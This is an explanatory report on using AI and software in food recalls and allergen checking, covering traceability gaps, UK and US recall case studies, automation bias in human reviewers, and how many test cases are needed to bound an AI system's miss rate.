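Suppose the sauce supplier tells the pie factory that one lot of sauce base contains mustard not listed in the specification. The factory used the lot to make white sauce for eight batches of cod pie. Staff put the leftover sauce into two batches of soup.

Tracing software starts from the lot and finds every batch that used it. It then looks for anything that used those batches, and continues until it finds nothing new.

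| Route | Affected batches | Batches the software finds |
|---|---|---|
| Sauce base → white sauce → cod pie | 8 | 8 |
| Sauce base → white sauce → leftovers → soup | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The software misses two batches of soup because nobody recorded the rework that went into them. The eight batches it lists were all affected, so a reviewer who checks each one against the records will find no mistake. But ten batches were affected in total, so the software's sensitivity is only 80%. If each batch of soup fills 2,000 pots, 4,000 pots with undeclared mustard stay on sale.

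To find the missing batches, the reviewer has to account for all of the white sauce. The factory mixed 500 kg for each batch of pies, or 4,000 kg in all. Each batch has 6,000 pies with 80 g of sauce in each, so the pies account for 3,840 kg. If the waste sheets show that staff threw away 60 kg, another 100 kg is missing. Checking the supplier's lot alone wouldn't reveal this, because all of the sauce base went into white sauce.

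Software can do this arithmetic for every recipe, but the result depends on how accurate the scales are. If the machine put 82 g in each pie instead of 80 g, the extra sauce would total 96 kg and account for nearly all the missing amount. Somebody should therefore also ask the workers on those shifts what they did with the leftovers.

It is hard to say where a recall should end when ingredients are stored in silos or tanks, because new deliveries mix with what is left of the old ones. If a factory refills a silo of contaminated flour whenever it is down to a fifth full, the old flour makes up 20% of the contents after the first refill, 4% after the second and 0.8% after the third. These figures assume perfect mixing, but flour tends to stick to the walls. The software can list every batch made from the silo since the bad delivery, but a competent person has to decide, based on the hazard,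 when the risk became small enough to leave later batches out of the recall.

Sometimes there are hardly any records to search. In 2025 investigators linked *Salmonella* infections to a food supplement made from eggshell membrane. Johnson and Whitby report that the UK maker had serious gaps in its traceability and record-keeping, and had sold far more of the product than officials first thought. A later patient had taken another brand, which used the same Chinese supplier but came from an American website with no identifiable UK business. The FSA needed the FDA's help to identify and contact the British customers, and better software at the factory couldn't have filled those gaps in the records.

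### Peanut in mustard, 2024

The UK's recall of mustard products shows how far one contaminated ingredient can spread. On 14 September 2024 a food business told the FSA that its supplier had found traces of peanut in mustard powder. Investigators traced the problem to FGS Ingredients, a Leicester company that imported mustard from India and made spice blends. Some of its customers had put the mustard into sauces, spices and flavoured mayonnaise that other companies used as ingredients, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Mustard ingredients and peanut contamination* (2024).

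| Date in 2024 | Extent of the recall |
|---|---|
| September | 48 products in the first recall |
| 18 October | FGS Ingredients withdraws and recalls everything it made with mustard |
| 14 November | 303 products from 56 brands |
| 20 November | 307 products from 59 brands |

The first figure comes from the trade magazine The Grocer, and the November count from the Food Standards Agency's *Mustard ingredients and peanut contamination* (2024). Johnson gives the final total, which took three allergy alerts and 31 updates to announce. The brands included Waitrose, Iceland and Domino's.

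Nearly five weeks passed between the first report and the importer's recall of all its mustard products. AI might have shortened that a little by helping each company search its own records faster, but each would still have had to wait for its supplier to name the ingredients to search for. A single search across the whole chain would require the companies to share their records in a compatible form, and competitors have little reason to do that.

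The scope also depended on the cause, which was disputed. The FSA received an analysis that attributed the problem to contamination where the mustard was grown, which could have affected other importers. The FSA disagreed and thought it more likely that the business had failed to control peanut as an allergen. When the incident ended, there was no evidence that mustard from other suppliers was affected. An LLM asked to summarise the file in October might well have repeated the first explanation as fact.

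While the tracing continued, the FSA told people with a peanut allergy to avoid all food containing mustard. The advice was crude, but it protected people from products that nobody had yet traced. The FSA lifted it after receiving assurances that the affected products were off the market and that the importer had taken steps to prevent more contamination.

### Telling the trade and the public

Recalled products can stay on sale even when a company has correctly decided which ones to recall. ByHeart, an American maker of infant formula, recalled some of its formula on 8 November 2025 because of a link to infant botulism, and extended the recall to all of it three days later. About 50 babies became ill in the outbreak. State, local and federal inspectors then made more than 4,000 checks on shops. They found recalled formula at over 175 locations in 36 states, according to the FDA.

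The FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. The failures it described were mostly simple ones, as reported in Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025):

- some staff didn't know about the recall
- others weren't sure which lots it covered, although it covered all of them
- new stock arrived after the notice and went on the shelves
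- several shops put formula that customers had returned back on sale

One Target store advertised the formula at $2 off in a promotion that began five days after the full recall. Fortune (2025) reports that another Target store sold some on 16 November despite an electronic block.

These failures followed a correct decision, at least from 11 November. The first decision was too narrow and may have caused some of the later confusion about lots if staff were still using the earlier notice. It is hard to say how common the failures were, because inspectors may have visited some shops more than once or chosen those where they expected trouble. The FDA's dates are also not quite consistent. The FDA says one shop still had the formula more than three weeks after the recall began, but also that it received no reports of formula on shelves after 26 November, only 18 days into the recall.

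Months later, in April 2026, Michigan officials found the formula in discount and salvage shops, which sell food that ordinary supermarkets no longer want. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Recalled ByHeart Infant Formula Still For Sale in Michigan* (2026) notes that no uniform system tracks such sales.

Nothing suggests that AI caused any of this, and a better model for finding batches wouldn't have helped, because the recall covered every batch. A simple program could have helped by comparing each shop's sales with the recall list every hour and calling the manager when a recalled product was sold, although it would still have missed the salvage shops.

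#### Wrong codes and old notices

AI can write a recall notice quickly, but it can also get the batch codes wrong. The sick babies had consumed formula from three Nara lots, and the codes for two of them, 709125280E14F2 and 709125288E14F2, differ by one digit. Nara recalled all its whole-milk formula, so a misprint would have mattered less than in a recall of a single lot, where it would make parents look for the wrong tin. Ordinary software should copy the codes from the approved list into the notice, and the LLM should write only the text around them. A competent person can then compare the finished notice with the list and with an actual pack, since the code may look different when printed on the pack.

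A correct notice can soon be out of date. ByHeart (2025) replaced its announcement of 11 November with a new version eight days later, and the mustard recall had 31 updates. Every notice should therefore carry a time and version number, and the company should replace old copies on its website and social media.

Advice about alternatives to a recalled product needs the same care. On the day ByHeart recalled all its formula, it recommended Nara's on Instagram and offered a discount code. The post stayed up for seven months, until journalists asked about it after Nara's recall, according to Truthout's *For Second Time in 7 Months, Baby Formula Linked to Infant Botulism*. In the few days between Nara's recall and the post's removal, a chatbot searching the web could have found the post and sent a worried parent to another recalled product.

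#### Asking a chatbot about a recall

Customers will ask chatbots whether the food in their fridge is safe. The danger is that a chatbot will confidently tell them a recalled product isn't affected. A chatbot using information from December 2025 that the cereulide recall didn't affect the UK might have repeated this to British parents in January, when it was no longer true.

A company's own chatbot should check the current recall list each time and ask for the product's name, size, batch code and date. If the code isn't on the list, the chatbot should say that the batch isn't currently listed, not that the food is safe. It should immediately refer anyone who mentions symptoms to a person or to emergency medical advice. If the lookup fails, it should give the recall helpline's number instead of answering from memory.

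### Speed against review

People can die while a recall waits for review, but an unnecessary recall costs money and makes customers less likely to take the next one seriously. An unnecessary recall as large as the cereulide recalls, during which the FSA had to work with retailers and manufacturers to make sure that some infant formula was still available, could also leave parents without food for their babies.

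A hold is much cheaper than a recall because the factory can reverse it. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *h* the harm per hour if unsafe food stays on sale, and *k* the cost per hour of holding the food. It is worth holding the food during the investigation if

*q* × *h* > *k*

The length of the investigation doesn't affect the threshold for holding food, because the cost of the hold and the harm it could prevent both grow in proportion to it. With invented figures of £300 an hour for the hold and £20,000 an hour for the harm it would prevent if the alert is real, the factory should hold the food if there is more than a 1.5% chance that the alert is real. If a recall would cost £500,000 and prevent £2 million of harm, the chance would need to be above 25%. An alert with a 5% chance of being real would therefore justify a hold, but not yet a recall.

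A hold works only for food that the business can still stop from reaching customers. For people who already have the food at home, every hour of review adds risk. A temporary warning can help protect them if the business isn't sure enough to recall the product. The FSA's advice to avoid mustard did this, although it covered far more food than turned out to be contaminated.

### Who may place a hold and who may lift it

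A careful factory already holds each new batch until a named person releases it. Recalls could work the same way. AI could be allowed to place a hold immediately, but only a competent person could close an alert, narrow the scope or lift the hold. No regulator appears to have made this a rule, and New Food doesn't discuss automatic holds.

| Action | Who may take it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
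| Open an alert, hold a batch or add one to the hold | Software or a person | Usually some lost hours and shelf life |
| Close an alert | A competent person | Nobody investigates a real hazard |
| Remove a batch from the list | A competent person | Part of the hazard stays on sale |
| Lift the hold | A competent person | All of it may go on sale |
| Announce a recall | A competent person | Wasted food and public alarm |

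The proposal suits the first hours of an incident, when information is poor and the factory can still undo a hold. It also lets an AI system that misses half the hazards add some protection, as long as people keep looking for the rest and don't assume a product is safe because the software hasn't flagged it.

It is harder to apply to signals, because software that ranks complaints can in effect close one by putting it so far down the list that nobody reads it. At five minutes each, the FSA's 12,504 signals would take one person about 28 weeks to read, which is possible for a national agency. A supermarket chain may receive far more complaints than its staff could read. It could let software sort complaints about price or dented packs, with a person checking a sample, but keep any complaint that mentions illness, an allergic reaction or a foreign object open until somebody has read it.

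Software can also narrow the scope by accident. If a clerk corrects a lot number in the database and the program runs its search again, a batch may disappear from the list. The correction may be right, but the batch should stay on hold until a person has confirmed the correction. The simplest way to ensure this is to permit the program to add batches to a hold but not to remove them.

False holds are a more serious problem. If the software stops good food every day, managers will start to lift holds without investigating. A company could also shut down a competitor's production by fabricating complaints. A factory can reduce both risks by requiring some supporting evidence before an automatic hold, such as a sensor reading or a complaint about a batch that really exists. A single unverified photograph could alert the manager on duty instead of triggering a hold. A report of serious illness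 should be enough for a hold even without supporting evidence.

The harm from a mistaken hold also depends on its size. Holding one batch of cod pies does little harm, but holding a country's main brand of infant formula could empty the shelves overnight. For essential foods, the software could immediately block stock in the manufacturer's own warehouse and call someone with the authority to stop sales nationally.

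Finally, somebody has to check that the hold works, since the Target store sold formula despite a block. Staff can test it by trying to dispatch a held pallet or scan a held product at the till. If the system allows either, they should remove the food by hand and find out why the hold failed.

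## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on a competent person checking the software's work. That check removes only some of the risk. Experiments suggest that people find far fewer faults after a machine has reported none.

### When both checks miss the same fault

Suppose an AI system reads labels and a reviewer then checks the ones it clears. A label with an undeclared allergen goes to print only if both of them miss the fault:

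share of faults that both miss = AI's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the faults the AI missed

If an AI checks 10,000 labels that each have an undeclared allergen and misses 2% of them, it wrongly clears 200. A reviewer who misses 10% of those lets 20 through. But if the reviewer checks less carefully because the AI cleared the labels, and misses 60%, 120 get through.

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's to estimate how often both will be wrong is valid only if they make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. A scan that is too blurred for the model may be too blurred for the reviewer as well, and she usually knows the model's result before she starts.

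Even with a 60% miss rate, the reviewer is useful, because she cuts the number of allergens that get through from 200 of the 10,000 to 120. That is also far fewer than the 1,000 that a reviewer with no AI would let through if she missed 10%. But if a poor AI system missed 20% of the allergens and the reviewer missed 60% of those, 1,200 would get through, and the factory would have been safer without the AI.

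*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes something similar in a Swedish test of breast screening. Radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers. The radiologists found 81% without it and 75% with it. The AI helped them find 16 cancers they had missed the first time, but they missed 39 they had found before.

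The radiologists' specificity rose from 67% to 86% with AI, and their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610. That trade-off would be acceptable in many jobs, but not in checking allergen labels. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues concluded that the AI had shifted the radiologists towards its own balance between false alarms and missed cases. A factory that sets its software to raise few alarms may therefore make its reviewers less suspicious too.

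### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Most measurements of this bias come from medicine, where researchers can often use a biopsy or a later scan to determine whether the person or the machine was right.

The most useful experiments compare the same cases with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme to examine 60 mammograms, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI.

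Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays and a sham AI system whose answers the researchers chose, in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They also cite an older study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which separate groups read mammograms with and without detection software. The table shows how often readers missed cancers that the software had missed.

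| Experiment | Miss rate without AI | Miss rate after the AI found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 29% | 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2.7% | 21% to 33%, depending on how the AI gave its results |
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 54% | 79% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies a lot. The chest X-ray figures are based on only five radiologists and four missed cancers, so they could easily be far from the true values.

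False alarms had less consistent effects. In Bernstein's experiment, they made radiologists more likely to order an unnecessary scan. But when the AI flagged healthy breasts, Taib's readers wrongly recalled fewer women than they had without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the research team wants developers to focus on avoiding misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The team also warned against adding too many prompts. Readers took 25 seconds over a case with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

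*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the largest effect. The team showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, very experienced readers scored 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the team didn't test the radiologists without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

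#### Trials with large language models

The first of two randomised trials with LLMs also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed AI advice was worse than none. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned the trial for physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. In mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice.

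The study shows that a good training course doesn't solve the problem. The physicians had recently spent 20 hours learning how AI goes wrong, and they could choose whether to consult it.

The second trial tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

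A factory could copy this cheaply by having other models rate each allergen list. But the researchers invented the errors in their study, and other models may catch invented errors more easily than the errors LLMs tend to make. If all the models treat "spice blend" as a complete entry, the list will get a green light even though the blend may contain unlisted allergens.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

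People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even without AI. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes the leading explanation. People who rarely see a target can still recognise one about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report it and may also stop searching sooner. Earlier studies found a similar pattern in radiologists and airport security officers, so professional training doesn't prevent it.

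Boredom may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people from the general public with targets in 10% or 50% of the images. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

AI makes this worse because it removes the easy faults. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, the software cleared 931 correct labels and two with an undeclared allergen. About one in 467 of the cleared labels therefore has a fault, compared with one in 50 labels before the factory bought the software. If the software improves, the reviewer's job becomes more monotonous, and she will probably miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

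Reviewers of the flagged labels, by contrast, have an advantage because more than a quarter of those labels have a real fault. But sorting doesn't always change prevalence much. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), pointed out that if AI removed half of the cases from a screening programme where 0.4% of people had the disease, prevalence among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

Many tests of reviewers are also too optimistic because errors are rarer in real work than in the test. In the Swedish women's original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists found 61% of the cancers. The later readers, working without AI on a set in which half of the women had cancer, found 81%. The readers and conditions differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a software supplier who tests a reviewer on a batch full of bad labels will probably overestimate the share she would catch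 in routine work.

### What experiments in food and factories add

The experiment closest to food inspection used a simulated chocolate factory. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) showed people pictures of chocolate moulds and asked whether any bar was faulty. A simulated AI system always displayed its verdict first, and for half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault.

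The boxes made people faster, and correctly placed boxes helped them find the fault. But when the AI correctly reported a fault and put the box around a perfect bar instead, people made more mistakes than they did without a box. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. Individuals varied a great deal.

Two studies outside food had different results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that factory workers inspected electronic products better when the AI explained its output. In *Lean back or lean in*, people looking for defects on circuit boards found fewer when they believed a robot was inspecting boards with them. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means making less effort because someone else is doing the job too. The robot experiment took place in a laboratory, where people know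 someone is watching, so the effect may be larger in a real factory.

None of this shows how often a food technologist misses an allergen, such as mustard, that an LLM has left off the list. There seems to be no published experiment on people who review specifications read by AI, or the batch summaries and recall lists it produces, so any figure for how often they miss errors is a guess.

Medical studies show that people miss more when an AI wrongly gives the all-clear. This affects even radiologists with 14 years' experience, so it probably affects food technologists too. But the percentages from medicine don't carry over to food safety. A radiologist has to interpret a faint shadow, while a technologist can often find the word "mustard" in a document, which should make the AI's mistakes easier to catch. But the technologist may have less training and be under pressure to send the artwork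 to the printer. The AI was also wrong unusually often in these experiments, for example in 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Staff who have seen an AI succeed 500 times in a row may trust it even more than the radiologists did.

### The FSA Science Council's worries

The FSA Science Council thought the most important risks might come from how people choose to work with AI, not from the technology itself. The evidence is stronger for some of the Council's four main worries than for others.

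The medical experiments support the worry about a false sense of security fairly well. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show automation creep, the gradual transfer of decisions to the machine. But the Swedish radiologists needed 38% less time per case with AI (13 seconds instead of 21), and a manager who sees a saving like that may soon give each reviewer more cases.

Loss of skill is plausible, since people forget skills they don't use, as they do languages. The Council gives no measurements of it in food, though it would matter greatly to a small firm whose only allergen expert leaves. The last worry is that badly run firms can use polished documents to hide their problems. Better review inside the firm won't help much with this, so an outside auditor would have to ask staff to explain the plan.

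The Council wanted behavioural research because it found that people know less about overreliance on AI in food than about the technical side. It suggested that the FSA commission the work itself, through its social science advisers, or with other funders. It also wanted researchers to study people who distrust and avoid AI, and people who try to game it. Until someone does this research, advice on how to review AI in food will have to come mostly from other fields.

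### Expertise, evidence and time

Experienced reviewers do better when the AI is wrong, but they still make mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. On those scans, inexperienced readers' share of "nothing here" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But Dratsch's most experienced group was right less than half the time when the AI was wrong, and another mammography experiment, the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found no significant difference in errors between levels of experience. The pilot also tried to influence readers' attitudes to AI beforehand, but this made no significant difference.

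A factory should still assign its best allergen technologist to the job, partly because a novice can't catch mistakes she doesn't know are possible.

What the reviewer sees on the screen also matters. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify, which is another reason to put the original specification next to the model's list. The evidence on the AI's own explanations is mixed. In Bernstein's experiment, boxes drawn around suspicious areas reduced misses of cancers the AI hadn't flagged from 33% to 21%, perhaps because they saved effort on the other X-rays. But according to the review, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and the misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment did harm.

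An LLM's highlights can be wrong in the same way as those boxes. The model might highlight a line on page 2 of a sauce's specification that lists no mustard, while the allergen table on page 9 lists it. The reviewer should therefore start with the highlighted line, then read the rest of the specification.

A reviewer needs enough time, but a minimum reading time may not help much by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and forcing them to respond more slowly didn't work. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did help. If a reviewer's attention drifts, she may spend an extra 30 seconds in front of the screen thinking about something else. Shorter sessions and more varied work might help more, though this is an inference from the mind-wandering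 study, which didn't test either.

### Authority to stop the line

Finding a problem doesn't help if the reviewer then does what the software recommends. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When they classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. A quality manager could similarly notice that the white sauce cooled too slowly and still release it because it is marked "ready to ship" on the screen.

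Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more when they have the power to stop a production line. But reviewers without that power can't keep a product they know is unsafe from leaving the factory, so this safeguard hardly needs an experiment. One model comes from drug manufacturing, where Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, recommend access controls so that only qualified people can approve or override an AI output. They also report that the EU's draft rules would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing uses, which would avoid relying on a reviewer to catch its errors there.

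Making reviewers personally responsible for their decisions is also a common suggestion. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports Dratsch's view that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. That is plausible, but accountability can also make people defer to the AI. Bernstein's team told radiologists in some sessions that the hospital record would include the AI's result, and in others that it wouldn't. The radiologists agreed with the AI's false alarms 86% of the time when they thought its result would be recorded, and 80.5% of the time when they thought it wouldn't. They also missed more cancers when they thought the AI's all-clear would be recorded, although that difference could have been due to chance.

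Reviewers feel safer agreeing with an AI system when a lawyer may read the file later. A factory that logs every override should log every approval in the same detail, and it shouldn't blame anyone for a reasonable hold that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, staff may learn that approving is the safest choice for themselves.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the reviewer reads the specification before seeing the AI's answer, as suggested for allergen labels, and writes down what she finds, her miss rate on the AI's mistakes should stay closer to the example's 10% than to its 60%.

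Human review is weakest once the reviewer sees the AI's answer. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared 185 medical students' diagnoses before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved on average, with 65 students becoming more accurate, but 26 became less accurate even though they had already made their own diagnoses. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy didn't change, so the students apparently couldn't tell good influence from bad.

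The software should therefore save her first answer and hold the label if the two answers list different allergens. The Swedish figures show how much this could help. Counting every cancer the radiologists caught in either session, they would have found 323 of the 379, or 85%, compared with 81% without AI and 75% with it. This would also cause more false alarms, at least as many as in the worse of the two sessions.

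A reviewer who makes her own judgment before seeing the AI's has to do the whole job herself, which takes away most of the time the AI would save. This makes sense for allergen lists and disputed batches, but few factories could afford it for every tray on the line.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

Factories already test metal detectors by sending a piece of metal of known size down the line. They could test reviewers the same way, by slipping labels with known mistakes into the pile. In the example where two of the 933 labels the software cleared were bad, adding 50 of these labels would raise the share of bad labels from one in 467 to about one in 19.

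Some evidence suggests that this would help. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which are tolerable when checking a label but less so when deciding on a recall. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect of rarity as hard to reduce, so a few planted labels probably won't eliminate it.

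Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which telling people the result after every case made them more reluctant to report rare faults, presumably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. It may be better to give reviewers feedback during the bursts of planted errors rather than after every routine label.

Planted errors also measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes, which nothing else in a factory does very well. If she misses 5 out of 50, her miss rate is probably between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but it can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves labels without checking them. The planted labels should resemble the AI's real mistakes, such as a missed compound ingredient, because a label that declares no allergens would test very little. The factory must also ensure that no planted label can reach the printer.

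A second reviewer, the obvious extra protection for the worst cases, does not always help. Having two people work together on the same search was among the remedies that failed for Wolfe's group. The Swedish radiologists also worked in pairs and discussed every case that either had flagged, but they still missed more cancers with AI, presumably because both could see its verdict. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that people are more likely to slack off when their partner is good at the job.

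The formula suggests that the second reviewer should start with a blank form, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Suppose the AI misses 2% of the allergens and the first reviewer, who has seen its answer, misses 60% of those. If the second reviewer has also seen the AI's answer and misses 60% of what is left, 0.72% of the allergens get through. If she has seen neither answer and misses only 10% of what is left, 0.12% get through. Some faults will still get past everyone, because a badly written specification misleads both people and software.

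### When people are no better than the software

All of this assumes that a person adds something, but in some tests people added very little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for physicians with an LLM and 74% for those without, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without one. The model is long out of date, but the result shows that people can also do harm by ignoring good advice.

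In screening for lung disease, *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening* found that three AI systems each detected more suspected cancers than the first human reader. They also raised 65 to 147 false alarms per 1,000 examinations, compared with two for the human readers. People have to deal with those alarms, so using AI that finds more faults can still require more staff.

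Not every study finds automation bias. RSNA reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists judged 150 mammography examinations more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. A randomised trial of a chatbot in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors just copied its assessments into their notes. Neither result contradicts the experiments with wrong advice, because AI can help on average and still mislead people on the cases it gets wrong. Those are the cases that matter when a severe allergen is involved.

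The case for AI is stronger in auditing. Participants told the FSA Science Council that human auditors disagree with each other and read only a sample of the records. Suppose one of a factory's 2,000 cleaning records is false. An auditor who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of even seeing the false one. Suppose instead that software checks all 2,000, with a 50% chance of flagging a false record and a 5% chance of flagging a good one. It would also give her about 100 to read, but with a 50% chance that the false one is among them.

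Even a fairly inaccurate AI system can make a day's reading ten times as likely to include the false record. The auditor should still pick some records at random, because the system may never flag some kinds of false record.

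## Testing, monitoring and recording the system

Reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors, so a factory needs to know how many the system makes. The only way to find out is to test the system on the factory's own documents, trays or samples before relying on it, and to keep testing it afterwards.

New Food advises businesses to agree on what counts as success before a pilot starts and to end the pilot by deciding whether to go ahead or stop. For allergen labels, the most important figure is the miss rate, the share of allergens in the documents that the system fails to report.

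### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the pie factory gives an LLM 300 specifications that contain mustard, and the LLM finds the mustard every time. It missed none in the test, but its true miss rate, *m*, is probably not zero. The chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *m*)^*n*. If that chance is 5%, then

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an LLM misses none of 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, because an LLM that missed mustard 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The quality manager needed 299 pies to find *Listeria* for the same reason. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the factory would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

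| Misses in the test | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 770 |

Only cases that contain the allergen count towards *n*. A software supplier might report that its product checked 3,000 labels without a dangerous error. If 2% of them had an undeclared allergen, the software found 60 faults, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 5%. The other 2,940 labels show how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it misses an allergen.

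A system can also score well overall and still be weak on one allergen. Schorr's older models did much worse on lupin than on milk. If the factory spreads 300 cases evenly over the 14 allergens, it has about 21 for each, and even a perfect score on the mustard cases leaves an upper bound of about 13% on the error rate for mustard. However, a specification that contains milk, wheat and mustard can count as a case for all three.

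The cases must also be independent. If 30 suppliers each provide ten specifications in their own layout, an LLM that can't read one supplier's layout may fail on all ten of its specifications. The test is then worth closer to 30 cases than 300, and the upper bound is nearer 10%. Running the LLM five times on each document shows whether its answers vary, but doesn't add independent cases.

A good system will often fail a test that allows no misses. An LLM that misses mustard in 0.2% of the cases that contain it has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 300 such cases. Its developer may be tempted to repeat the test until it passes, but a worse system could also pass this way. One that misses 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. It is better to use more cases, decide beforehand how many misses to allow, and record every attempt.

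Small firms will struggle to collect enough cases. A bakery with 30 label changes a year would need ten years to gather 300. It could use old specifications whose allergens it already knows, or pool documents with other bakeries. The FSA Science Council suggests synthetic data as one way to test systems independently, though invented documents may be easier for the LLM to read than real ones. A firm that can't gather enough evidence can still use the LLM as an extra check after somebody has read the whole specification.

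### The draft rules for medicines

Food businesses have no official test procedure for AI as detailed as the one proposed for drug makers in PIC/S's *Annex 22*. PIC/S, a scheme through which medicine inspectorates around the world cooperate, prepared the six-page draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Food factories can use most of the draft, but neither it nor the final version will bind them, because the annex covers only medicines and their active substances.

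| Stage | What the draft asks for | What the pie factory might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Describe the task and all the common and rare inputs | List the languages, layouts and scan qualities of its suppliers' specifications |
| Acceptance criteria | Set them before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | Measure how many allergens its technologists miss now |
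| Test data | Cover every subgroup with enough cases, and verify the right answers | Have two people agree on the allergens in each specification |
| Independence | Keep test data away from the people who train the model | Lock the test specifications away from the software supplier |
| Explanation | Record what led to each result, and check that it is relevant | Confirm that the camera reacted to the bone, not to a crease in the tray |
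| Confidence | Consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low | Send doubtful images to a person |
| Operation | Control changes, watch for drift and record human review | Retest after changes and keep a decision log |

Some of the detailed requirements would prevent mistakes described earlier. Anyone who excludes test data has to justify it, so a developer couldn't leave out images from a steamed-up camera without explanation. Physical objects used in training generally can't be reused in the final test, so a fish bone used to train the X-ray model can't also be used to test whether it recognises bones.

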